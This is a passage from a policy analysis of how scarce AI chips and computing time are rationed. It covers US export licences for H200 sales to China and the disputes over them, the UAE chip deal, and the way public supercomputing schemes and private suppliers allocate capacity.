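Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, regard this as equivalent to a tax on robots and computing hardware that pays for a basic income. They think permits would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because companies must buy them before building anything.

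The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes the plan's American caps for 2032 as 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalent chips, with robot permits at about $200,000 each. Selling 80 million permits at that price would raise $16 trillion, or roughly $46,000 per American, close to the $45,000 dividend that the plan envisages for that year. If the government gave the permits away, that value would go to the companies that received them. The reviewer expects robot permits to cost even more than $200,000, but nobody can forecast the price with much confidence.

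The same review identifies a harder problem, dividing the cap between the United States and China. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already has. Each government could auction permits to companies, but the two would first have to negotiate how many permits each country gets.

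## Case-by-case approval of chip export licences

Auctions and lotteries of export licences depend on officials first screening out dangerous buyers. Under case-by-case approval, officials extend that judgement to the whole decision, including how many chips a buyer gets and on what conditions.

The argument for case-by-case approval is that security depends on facts about the buyer that officials can't learn from an auction or a lottery. Suppose a sale would bring the United States $100 million in profit and tax, but would do $2 billion of damage if the buyer passed the chips to a weapons programme. The sale is worth allowing only if the chance of the buyer doing so is below 5%, because 5% of $2 billion is $100 million. A high bid doesn't show that the risk is low. Officials can estimate it by finding out who owns the buyer, who rents its computers and what intelligence agencies know about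 these owners and customers.

Officials can also reduce the risk of a sale. If guards and customer checks cut it from 8% to 3%, officials can approve a sale they would otherwise have refused. They can also approve part of an order, whereas a screening test before an auction can only admit or exclude a company.

The drawback is that hardly anyone else can check an official's estimate of the risk. An official who puts it at 3% instead of 8% in effect grants the licence, and the evidence for either figure may be secret.

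### An H200 application, step by step

Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell H200s to China under a presumption of denial. President Donald Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow the sales, and BIS issued a matching rule on 13 January, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Under the Bureau of Industry and Security rule, an application goes through these steps:

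1. The exporter shows that the chip is weak enough. It must be under the rule's limits on TPP (21,000) and memory bandwidth, as the H200 is, and it must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
2. The buyer must be in China or Macau, and the chips must leave from the United States. A Chinese company that wants them for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.
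3. The exporter certifies that the sale won't delay American orders or exceed half of American shipments. It also confirms that the chips are not for military use and that no military user will have remote access to them.
4. The exporter describes the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its own customers. If the buyer rents out computing time, the exporter lists every intended remote user that is based in, or has a parent company in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela.
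5. The exporter verifies that the buyer won't transfer the weights of models trained on the chips (the numbers a model has learned) to anyone the application doesn't name, unless BIS agrees.
6. BIS and other departments decide. The Commerce Department has said that it makes licensing decisions together with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, according to Zonebourse's *Les États-Unis ont approuvé 192 licences d'exportation pour des entreprises chinoises*.
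7. Before each shipment leaves, an independent American laboratory tests a sample of the chips, which it chooses itself, to confirm that they are no more powerful than the exporter claimed.

The laboratory test is the most convincing of these checks because it measures a physical fact and the laboratory may have no stake in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can also disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. But a chip that passes the test can still end up with the wrong user.

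The customer checks are weaker because most of the information comes from the buyer, through an exporter that wants to make the sale. BIS estimated that 100 extra applications a year would add 28.3 hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes each. That estimate probably covers only the form, since investigating the tenants of a large data centre would take much longer.

Meeting every condition moves an application from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but officials can still refuse the licence. The rule doesn't specify how much risk is too much, so officials could give different answers to two equally good applications without breaking the rule.

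Even the change in review policy may matter less than it seems. From November 2020 to April 2021, BIS approved 113 of 169 applications to supply the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, supposedly under a presumption of denial. It refused only two and returned 48 without a decision, according to Mondaq's *BIS Releases Statistics On Export Licenses To Huawei And SMIC*. But 105 of the 113 approvals were for goods that usually need no licence for China. The Commerce Department has also pointed out that exporters tend to apply when they expect to succeed. An approval rate is therefore a poor measure of how strict an office is.

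### What BIS approved

Licence applications are normally confidential, so outsiders knew little about the H200 decisions until 19 November 2026. That day Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish the records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the law's history.

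According to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), companies had applied to sell 3,444,160 H200s and MI325Xs to Chinese customers. By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 of these chips, or about 26%, across 21 applications. The approved total is slightly above the maximum of about 817,000 that IFP estimated the 50% limit would allow, but below IFP's upper figure of one million.

Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, give details for four buyers that are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies:

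| Buyer | Requested | Approved | On the Pentagon's list at approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | Yes, since January 2025 |
| Alibaba | about 950,000 | 75,000 | No, added in June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | No, added in June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | No, added in June 2026 |

The Pentagon had also briefly listed Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February 2026 before withdrawing that version of the list, so officials had some warning about all four companies.

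The figure for Tencent's request is doubtful. J News Network reports that Nvidia applied on 19 December 2025 to sell Tencent 445,000 H200s. Both figures could be right if Nvidia later withdrew that application and filed a smaller one.

A company on the Pentagon's list of military companies can still get an export licence. The list restricts what the Pentagon itself may buy, as HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026) explains, while the Commerce Department keeps a separate blacklist for exports, the Entity List. A company with military ties may also run an ordinary cloud business, and the licence depends on how the particular chips will be used. Even so, the January rule bars military end users, and the Pentagon called Tencent a military company while the Commerce Department approved 150,000 chips for it. These decisions may be consistent because the legal definitions differ, but officials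 ought to explain such an approval in writing.

*House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, reports that Tencent's chips were split evenly between Nvidia and AMD, but Eastland and Ford found that the records did not specify the chips. If RedState is right, BIS approved 75,000 MI325Xs for Tencent alone, when IFP had estimated a limit of 29,600 for all Chinese buyers. That would mean either that AMD had sold far more of these chips in the United States than IFP assumed, or that BIS approved more than AMD could legally have shipped at the time.

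Requests for about 2.56 million chips had not succeeded by 11 May. HeadTopics reports that BIS refused applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. These refusals follow from the second step above, with the odd result that Alibaba could get a licence for H200s in China but not in Malaysia, which American inspectors could probably visit more easily. BIS may have refused the other 1.5 million or so chips, cut them from larger orders or not yet decided.

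BIS gave Alibaba only 8% of its request, which suggests that officials weren't approving applications automatically. But the low approval rate doesn't prove that BIS was strict, since a company that expects a cut has good reason to ask for more than it needs.

### Applications that all claimed low risk

Every application from Nvidia and AMD described the risk of diversion as "low", according to the committee, so that rating can't help an official tell a safe buyer from a dangerous one.

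Some of the companies named in the applications raise doubts about that answer. Dhar writes in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* that many of Nvidia's applications named Maginfra, Beijing New Matrix Information Technologies or Aivres Systems as possible installers of the equipment. New York Times reporters visited the Chinese offices of the first two and found them empty. Mast called both "fake companies", and his committee described them as possible fronts for smuggling. The empty offices are a good reason to investigate, but they don't prove smuggling.

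BIS approved Maginfra itself as a buyer of H200s in July, according to Forkast, before the newspaper first raised these concerns in September and October. Officials could not yet have read the newspaper's findings, but they could have asked somebody to visit the office. BIS also approved a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE at about the same time as Maginfra, so the total for May is no longer complete.

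In April Nvidia also applied to sell 40,800 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service. Dhar reports that New Century Lettall was once partly owned by an investment firm controlled by the sister of Alice Huang. Huang is a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possible chip smuggling. Nvidia said that it "did not and will not" ship an H200 to New Century Lettall.

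### How few chips arrived

Most of the approved chips probably never reached China. On 24 February a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s there (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported that by mid-May BIS had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, but Beijing had told the companies to wait. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress on 14 July that shipments had begun but were "very few" (Shepardson and Freifeld).

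In August, China's government let ByteDance and Tencent import a limited number of Nvidia H200 chips under its own import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, describes this as too late for Nvidia because Chinese chip makers had already taken much of the market.

Eastland and Ford report that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue. At the earlier reported price of $27,000 a chip, that is roughly 89,000 chips, or a tenth of the number BIS had approved for Nvidia and AMD by May. On 17 November Nvidia told investors that it had stopped all H200 shipments to China, but gave no reason.

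For most of 2026, permission for chip sales to China was harder to get from Beijing than from Washington. An American licence is worth very little if the buyer's government won't let the buyer use it, however the buyer got it. China's refusals reduce the practical harm from any bad approvals but don't excuse them, since American officials could not have known in advance that China would refuse most of the chips.

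BIS responded to the release by pointing to its "long track record of transparency with Congress" and to the extra security requirements in the January rule, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Nvidia called its shipments legal and authorised. It said the review had taken more than half a year and the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. AMD said it complies with American export law and has rigorous procedures for doing so.

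### Nvidia's access to officials

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could reach people far above the officials who review licences. Eastland and Ford write that he lobbied intensely before Trump allowed H200 sales. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Huang told House committees on 1 December that he had exchanged disappearing messages with Trump and that Nvidia had donated $25 million to the president's White House ballroom project. Huang had resigned on 12 November over an affair with Alice Huang, whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China has denied the allegation. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later, after Vice President JD Vance phoned its board to urge his return.

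At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, said that Huang had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration and another $1 million to dine with him at Mar-a-Lago. She asked whether these gifts explained why the administration had not stopped more chips from reaching China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She also said that Trump and the family of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly own Nvidia shares.

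These contacts and gifts show that Huang had access to the president, but they don't show that it got him a licence. A former official told CBS News (*Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*) that Commerce staff learned of the H200 decision from The New York Times, and that Trump and Huang had clearly made the decision between them. A president may set export policy, and may listen to a company first. But if the former official is right, Nvidia won its most valuable concession before BIS received any applications under the new rule, so careful review of those applications could only limit the concession's effect.

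### Reports that smuggling inquiries stalled

A more serious allegation is that the Commerce Department held back investigations to protect Nvidia's business. It rests mainly on four unnamed sources in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*. One said there had been 50 or 60 investigations involving Nvidia chips and other companies, and that these were "macheted down" after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives. Another said Kessler and Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, spoke several times a day. According to these sources, investigators became so frustrated that they began passing cases to the FBI.

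Lutnick's spokesman called any allegation that Lutnick had interfered in cases "completely false". Huang denies knowing of any export violations, and denies that Nvidia sold restricted chips to customers it believed were diverting them.

The Commerce Department added no companies to the Entity List for about 13 months, until it added Megaspeed in November 2026. CBS News' sources put the gap at 18 months, but the Federal Register shows additions on 9 October 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said on the record that he was frustrated by the delay in restricting exports to Megaspeed. His department had wanted to act, but the decision belonged to Commerce.

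This is good evidence of delay, but not of its cause. Officials told The Wire China for *Walling Off China* (2025) that trade negotiations had taken priority over export controls. Former staff told CBS News that Kessler insisted on approving even minor decisions, and that up to 50 skilled employees had left in 18 months. Dozens of cases could stall under these conditions even if nobody was trying to help Nvidia. Only internal records could show whether officials closed a particular case because Nvidia asked them to, and nobody has published such records.

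Evidence was sometimes strong enough to use. In one case that investigators reportedly took to the FBI, BIS had begun looking into Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, and the Justice Department later charged the company's co-founder with smuggling $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. He denies the charges.

Megaspeed's case is less advanced. The company bought up to $13 billion of Nvidia servers and rented out computing power to Chinese firms. The Justice and Commerce Departments say it is under criminal investigation for possibly smuggling chips into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the administration has not presented evidence that the company diverted any chips, according to Mint's *‘I have nothing to hide’*. The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia as part of its smuggling investigations, but an unnamed person told NPR, in a story carried by KIOS, that Nvidia was not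 a target.

Lutnick is due to answer questions at a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, had invited him for 10 December and threatened a subpoena when he withdrew. A plan for a closed interview followed, but senators from both parties objected and Lutnick agreed to appear in public. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) confirmed this on 3 December.

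House Democrats are also examining whether the interests of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick used to run and his sons now lead, affected his decisions on chips. NDTV Profit's *Trump Aide Lutnick Skips Public Hearing, Agrees To Testify Under Oath* notes that they have not established any wrongdoing. Trump said on 20 November that he had "not lost confidence" in Lutnick.

### Chinese companies that rent chips abroad

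A company in Beijing can train a model on chips in Singapore without importing any of them. The January rule requires exporters to list remote users, but only for chips they want to sell into China. Most data centres elsewhere could rent chips to Chinese customers without asking BIS for permission.

The remote-access rule that BIS announced on 16 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides a Chinese company with more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. A Chinese company might be able to avoid the rule by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres, unless officials treated the rentals as a single arrangement.

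The new rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to CBS News. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar called it "an important step". Bessent said that, with remote access curtailed, "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

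BIS will now have to judge many more buyers, including data-centre companies whose customers may change every month. It has to do this without several of its most experienced people. The top deputy posts for licensing and enforcement are vacant, and two senior specialists in export controls left early in Lutnick's term.

Licences also affect only the companies that apply for them. The research group Epoch AI estimated that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, CBS News reports. Even the lowest figure is more than three times the 89,000 or so H200s that Nvidia seems to have sold there legally in the three months to October. The range is wide, but it suggests that finding diverted chips matters at least as much as reviewing applications well.

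### The UAE and World Liberty Financial

The second dispute is about whether a foreign official's investment in a Trump family business affected decisions on chips. Days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that two of Trump's sons had co-founded in 2024. In May 2025 the administration agreed to let the UAE buy 500,000 advanced AI chips, including 100,000 for G42, an AI company that Tahnoon controls.

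House Oversight Democrats (2026) asked the Commerce Department's inspector general in February to investigate whether the two were connected. Citing press reports, they put the investment at $500 million. About $187 million of the first $250 million reportedly went to Trump family companies, and $31 million to companies linked to Steve Witkoff, Trump's special envoy. G42's chief executive and top lawyer took two of the five seats on World Liberty's board, alongside Eric Trump and Witkoff's son Zach.

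The Wall Street Journal first reported the stake in January 2026. So when the government made the chip agreement, outsiders could not have known that one of its main beneficiaries was also a business partner of the president's family.

The administration went further in July 2026, when BIS moved the UAE out of two groups of countries that the United States considers a proliferation risk and into Country Group A:5, which is for its most trusted partners. The UAE's government and approved companies could then get many sensitive goods without individual licences, according to the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026). In an August letter to Lutnick, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, Warren wrote that G42 was among the approved companies. She also noted that the UAE is the only country in the group that belongs to no international agreements on controlling such exports.

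Warren cited a Politico report that the White House had overruled Commerce staff who warned of chips being diverted to China. She also cited a Wall Street Journal report that Tahnoon had asked American officials for chips after making his investment. If both reports are accurate, a business partner of the president's family asked for a favour and got it against expert advice. That would be a serious conflict of interest even without an explicit bargain.

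No one has shown that there was a bargain, or that the administration would have refused the chips without the investment. The administration had other reasons to favour the UAE, which had promised to match its spending on AI at home with investment in the United States. Another Wall Street Journal article that Warren cited described the chip access as a reward for supporting the American war in Iran. These motives could explain both decisions, though they don't rule out a financial motive.

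Kessler testified in July that he had not discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty or the president's family. According to Kamlager-Dove, he did not answer when she asked whether Lutnick had. The Democrats' letters include no reply to the allegations from World Liberty or the White House.

The July change also removed some of the discretion that the argument for case-by-case approval depends on. Previously, officials could ask who would use each shipment to G42 and change their decision if they learned something new. Under a standing exemption, one decision covers many shipments. The November rule restored licence requirements for some exports to the UAE, but only after four months.

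Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked Lutnick for the records of the review, including any written objections from the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Those records should show whether security officials agreed to the change and, if not, who overruled them.

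## Sharing out computing time on public machines and by private suppliers

A researcher who can't buy accelerators can apply for time on a public computer. Governments mostly give this time away, measured in GPU hours (one accelerator running for one hour). An H200 cost about $4 an hour to rent at the end of 2025, so at that rate a million GPU hours is worth about $4 million. Applicants therefore have much the same reason to compete for this time as for an under-priced export licence.

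Public computing centres ration computing time in two stages. Officials or reviewers award each project a number of hours to use over several months. A program called a scheduler then selects which waiting job runs next.

### How public schemes choose projects

Most schemes have a quick route for small requests and a slower one for large requests.

| Route | Size of award | Method | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
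| EuroHPC Playground | 5,000 GPU hours | First come, first served | 2 working days |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane | 10,000–50,000 GPU hours | First come, first served | 4 working days |
| EuroHPC Large Scale | 50,000–2.4 million GPU hours | Expert review | 2 weeks after a cut-off date |
| UK Rapid Access (small firms) | 20,000 GPU hours | Staff check | Up to 2 weeks |
| UK Gateway | 10,000 GPU hours | Staff review, partial lottery | About a month |
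| UK open access call, 2026 | 50,000–1.4 million GPU hours | Applicants' review, partial lottery | At least 5 weeks after the deadline |
| US ACCESS, smaller projects | Credits | Review that grows with the request | About 2 weeks |
| US NAIRR pilot, research | Varies | Peer review, then matching | Up to 3 months |

EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing body, grants access fastest because it requires the least from applicants. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) describes checks on eligibility and technical fit, with no competition between applicants. This is reasonable because the awards are small. IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025) gives the size as 5,000 GPU hours, enough to keep only two chips busy for three months. Large requests go to reviewers after one of two cut-off dates each month, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*. Winners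 of certain EU innovation awards skip the evaluation and get priority, according to slides from Adra (2025), a European AI and robotics association. A committee that picks companies for a grant can therefore also decide who gets computing time first.

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) allocates computing time using both judgement and a lottery. It consists of Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Zenith in Cambridge, which replaced an older machine in the scheme in October 2026. The government spent £36 million on the Cambridge upgrade, which uses AMD chips, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026).

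*Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, from UKRI, the government's research funding agency, sets out the Gateway rules. A member of staff reviews each application, and officials sort them into three tiers. Every fortnight they give hours to the top tier, favouring people who haven't used AIRR before, and draw at random if there aren't enough hours for everyone. Any hours left over go to the middle tier in the same way. A researcher may submit any number of separate projects, so a large laboratory can improve its odds by splitting up its work.

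For large projects, the government's *AI open access call* offered up to 8 million GPU hours in 2026, about two months of Isambard-AI's full capacity. Companies that apply must spend some of their own money. In a small firm's experimental development project, for example, free computing time can cover at most 45% of the total cost. This discourages frivolous requests but favours firms that already have investors.

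Demand far exceeds supply. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that over 200 applicants asked for more than 67 million GPU hours in three months. Meeting those requests would use all of Isambard-AI for about 17 months.

In the United States, ACCESS allocates time on machines funded largely by the National Science Foundation (NSF). Most projects receive credits, which they exchange for time on a machine at a published rate. If an hour takes 50 credits on a new machine and 20 on an old one, 100,000 credits provide 2,000 hours on the first or 5,000 on the second. The machine's operator can refuse the exchange. Projects get half their credits at the start and the rest after a progress report, which limits the loss from a bad award.

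ACCESS reviews its largest requests twice a year. A committee decides how much time each project deserves without considering how much is available. If the total exceeds the supply, a formula cuts large awards by more than small ones. The cuts are not always severe. In one round in late 2024, ACCESS gave 90 projects an average of 90% of what they requested.

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) combines public machines with services donated by companies. Its pilot has supported over 800 research projects, according to NSF, which is now turning it into a permanent programme. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists publicly funded machines that include 1,360 H100-generation chips, a quarter as many as Isambard-AI has. Nvidia, Amazon and Google had paused their cloud contributions at the time.

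India charges most users a subsidised price for time on its chips. A minister said in March 2026 that 38,231 chips were available at about 65 rupees (roughly $0.70) an hour, according to New Kerala's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). Government bodies ran 78 of the 190 approved projects, and startups and small firms ran 46. The usual subsidy was 40%, but companies chosen to build large general-purpose models got 100%, as Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reported. The government chose 12 startups from more than 500 proposals, according to its press office, the Press Information Bureau.

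A scheme can have many chips and still give most of them to one user. Of the first 4,423 chips that India allocated, 4,096 went to one startup, Sarvam AI, according to *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies*, a press report reposted on a forum. Training a large model takes thousands of chips at once, so such a large share isn't evidence of favouritism, but it makes the choice of startup very important.

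### Reserved time, padded requests and slow reviews

In *FAIR-Compute*, Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) studied how Britain shares out research computing. Between February and June 2026, they interviewed seven organisations that run, fund or oversee public machines. Of the ten people who answered their survey, six run or support the machines and four work mainly in funding, policy or management, so the survey gives only second-hand evidence about ordinary users.

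Every operator interviewed for the study distinguished between reserving a machine and using it. If a researcher reserves eight chips for ten hours but runs calculations for only four, the project has used 32 of its 80 reserved GPU hours, or 40%. Most centres would record and charge for all 80, so their accounts can't show whether anyone did useful work. The study recommends measuring both reserved and used hours. A target of 100% would be unrealistic, though. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) reports that even busy clusters reach only 45–55% of their chips' theoretical speed.

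DiRAC, a British service for physicists and astronomers, cancels unused credits every quarter. It also questions small projects that use less than 50% of their allocation and large ones that use less than 80%. This discourages hoarding, but it could also lead people to run pointless jobs before the quarter ends.

Users often ask for more running time than they expect to need, because many systems stop a job that overruns. Zachariadis and colleagues describe the choice with a simple formula:

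expected benefit = value of the result − cost of waiting − any penalty

Suppose a job normally takes eight hours but has a 10% chance of taking twelve, and losing it would cost $1,000. If the user requests only eight hours, the expected loss is $100. Requesting twelve may mean a longer wait, because long slots are harder to fit in, but if the extra wait costs $30, it is sensible to request the longer slot. The study recommends mild penalties for people who persistently ask for too much time. Its simulations didn't test penalties, so the support for them comes from theory and from centres that already use them.

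Operators said reviewing applications takes about 60 to 100 hours a round. The study concludes that this work limits the system more than the hardware does. But DiRAC assesses about 67 applications a round, so even 100 hours would allow only about an hour and a half for each. Some rounds last for months, so much of the delay probably comes from waiting for committees to meet. More frequent meetings might help as much as shorter reviews.

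### Four simulations of scheduling

A scheduler gives each waiting job a score, usually a weighted sum of how long it has waited, how little its owner has used the machine recently, its size and its priority class. Suppose a job gets one point per hour of waiting and up to 50 points for low recent use. A heavy user's job that has waited 40 hours and gets 5 points for recent use scores 45. A light user's job that has waited 10 hours and gets 45 points for recent use scores 55, so it runs first. If the operator doubles the weight on waiting, the scores become 85 and 65, and the heavy user's job runs first. An operator can therefore change whose jobs run first without changing any project's award.

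No British centre could release job records in time, so Zachariadis and colleagues used records from Anvil, an American university machine. Anvil was only about 25% busy in these records, and the choice of rule hardly mattered at that level, so they created heavier artificial workloads from the same data. Each result comes from a single artificial workload, so the exact figures are only a rough guide.

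The first simulation found no set of weights that was best on every measure. One set kept the machine 87.4% busy with an average wait of 380 minutes. Another cut the average wait to 342 minutes and still kept the machine 87.1% busy.

The second study compared simple rules with a benchmark scheduler that was given details of every job in advance. The average wait was 113 minutes under first come, first served, 81 under a rule that ranks jobs by size, 83 under a tuned mix of weights and 84 under the benchmark. The size rule and the tuned mix could beat the benchmark because it minimised a slightly different measure and its software didn't always find the best schedule. The study advises operators to tune their existing schedulers instead of replacing them. But the size rule did at least as well as the tuned mix on every measure reported, so the results support using a simple rule more than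 they support tuning.

The third simulation was about information that users have and the scheduler lacks. When a fifth of the jobs became shorter, the average wait fell from 222 to 195 minutes, but some unchanged jobs moved back in the queue. In a separate test with deadlines, the benchmark finished all 500 jobs on time. Three simple rules finished about 340 on time and achieved only two-thirds of the jobs' total scientific value, even though they kept the machine busier and jobs waited about half as long on average as under the benchmark.

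This seriously limits the finding that simple rules come close to the benchmark. The study suggests giving priority to urgent or valuable work, but two of the three rules already took deadlines or value into account, and they did no better. A successful rule would probably need to plan further ahead. Giving urgent work priority would also give users a reason to exaggerate how urgent their work is.

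The fourth simulation connected two machines and compared rules for moving jobs between them.

| Rule | Average wait, one machine busy (minutes) | Jobs moved | Average wait, both busy (minutes) | Jobs moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never move a job | 127.8 | 0 | 133.8 | 0 |
| Send each job where it should finish first | 4.0 | 19,376 | 51.3 | 25,267 |
| Add a time penalty for moving | 18.9 | 23,205 | 71.6 | 21,871 |
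| Move only for a large enough saving | 4.7 | 10,064 | 58.0 | 11,390 |
| Also require spare room at the other machine | 9.0 | 10,499 | 69.6 | 7,552 |

Free choice gave the shortest waits in both cases, but it sent almost 6,000 jobs from the quiet machine to the busy one. Zachariadis and colleagues compare this to drivers who each take the fastest road and together cause a traffic jam. They didn't measure whether local users suffered, and their model leaves out the time needed to move data. The most useful result is that, with one machine busy, the rule requiring a large enough saving halved the number of transfers and added less than a minute to the average wait.

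### Reviewers who know the applicants

The people best able to judge a specialised proposal often know its author or compete with them. A reviewer can help a former student without a bribe by giving a slightly generous score. ACCESS therefore bars reviewers from assessing or hearing discussion of proposals from their own institution, former students, advisers and recent collaborators. Reviewers with a large request of their own can't take part in the meeting that considers it.

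In the UK open access call, applicants reviewed up to five of each other's proposals, and anyone who missed the deadline was disqualified. To stop applicants from gaining by marking down rivals, the organisers assigned proposals so that a reviewer's scores couldn't affect the ranking of the reviewer's own application. Reviewers could still help a friend, but the partial lottery limited this because a higher score made no difference unless it moved the friend's application into a higher tier.

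At NAIRR, representatives of every provider, including private companies, sit on the committee that matches projects to machines. A company could use that position to favour likely customers or to learn about unpublished research. Dahan and colleagues note that applicants who want only publicly funded machines can ask that the private partners not see their proposals.

Early notice of a call for applications helps more when applicants need time to qualify. In an earlier British round, UKRI expected applicants to have used a smaller award or to spend their first month proving that their plans would work. A laboratory that heard of the call months ahead could get a small award first, while a rival that learned of it from the public notice would have less time to do so.

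Investment can also create a conflict of interest in a public scheme. Britain's state-backed Sovereign AI fund buys stakes in startups and offers selected companies up to a million GPU hours, according to its *Offer Beyond Investment*. Free computing time can make the fund's investments more valuable, so a startup that turned down the fund's money might reasonably worry about its chances of getting computing time. The arrangement is defensible because taxpayers share in the gain, but using separate panels to choose investments and allocate computing time would help.

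### How private suppliers ration

Private suppliers can choose their customers without publishing any rule. In February 2024, when H100s were scarce, Jensen Huang told analysts that Nvidia tried to allocate chips fairly and avoid sending them to data centres that weren't ready. But customers can't see the queue, so they can't tell whether Nvidia applies the readiness test equally.

A place near the front of the queue can be very valuable. A cloud company that gets 10,000 new chips three months before its rivals, and rents them out constantly at $4 an hour each, takes in about $88 million in revenue over those months. It may also sign up customers who would otherwise go elsewhere.

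Cloud companies ration much of their capacity through long contracts. CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out Nvidia chips, said in its 2025 share prospectus that committed contracts had provided 96% of its revenue in 2024. Customers typically paid 15–25% of the contract's value in advance. These contracts help CoreWeave borrow money for more chips, but they favour customers who can commit for years and leave a small laboratory that needs 500 chips for a month to find whatever capacity remains.

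The large cloud companies also set quotas on how many chips an account can use at once. A new account's quota for the most powerful chips is often zero, so the customer has to ask for more. Quotas limit fraud and unpaid bills, but staff can also use them to decide who gets scarce chips. A higher quota doesn't guarantee that any chips will be available.

Exchanges rely more on price to allocate computing time. Owners of spare chips can use exchanges such as SF Compute and Compute Exchange to sell time on them to other companies. Amazon ran an earlier market for spare computing time from 2009 to 2017. Customers named the most they would pay, everyone paid the same changing price, and Amazon could interrupt a customer's work when the price rose above that customer's limit. Orna Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues at the Technion in Israel analysed the prices in 2011 and concluded that Amazon probably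 set most of them through a hidden minimum price that changed over time. A company that sells its own chips on an exchange it runs should therefore publish its minimum price, because otherwise customers can't tell whether high prices reflect demand.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Nvidia has bought shares in several companies that buy or rent its chips. In 2023 it invested in CoreWeave, which was among the first cloud companies to offer H100s on a large scale. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay for computing capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell to others, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. The same month, Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. It said its investments wouldn't affect supply to other customers, and that every customer would remain a top priority whether or not Nvidia owned a stake.

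Early deliveries to CoreWeave don't prove favouritism, because the company may have ordered early and had data centres ready. Nvidia's shares in CoreWeave give it only a weak motive to favour the company. If Nvidia owns 7% of a customer and early chips add $100 million to that customer's profits, Nvidia's share is $7 million. Nvidia has a stronger reason to support specialist cloud companies. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design chips that compete with Nvidia's, and depending on them for most of its sales would be risky.

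Nvidia has disclosed in its annual reports that authorities in the European Union, Britain, China and South Korea have asked about how it allocates supply and about its investments in AI companies. In June 2024 France's competition authority expressed concern about Nvidia's investments in specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether Nvidia penalised customers who also bought rival chips. Nvidia said that it had not received a subpoena, that it "wins on merit" and that customers can choose whatever suits them best.

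By the end of 2025, none of these authorities had published a finding that Nvidia gave priority to companies it had invested in. To test the claim, a regulator would need Nvidia's order book. It could then compare delivery times for companies with and without Nvidia's investment that had placed similar orders at about the same time and had data centres ready.

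## Setting the price of a licence

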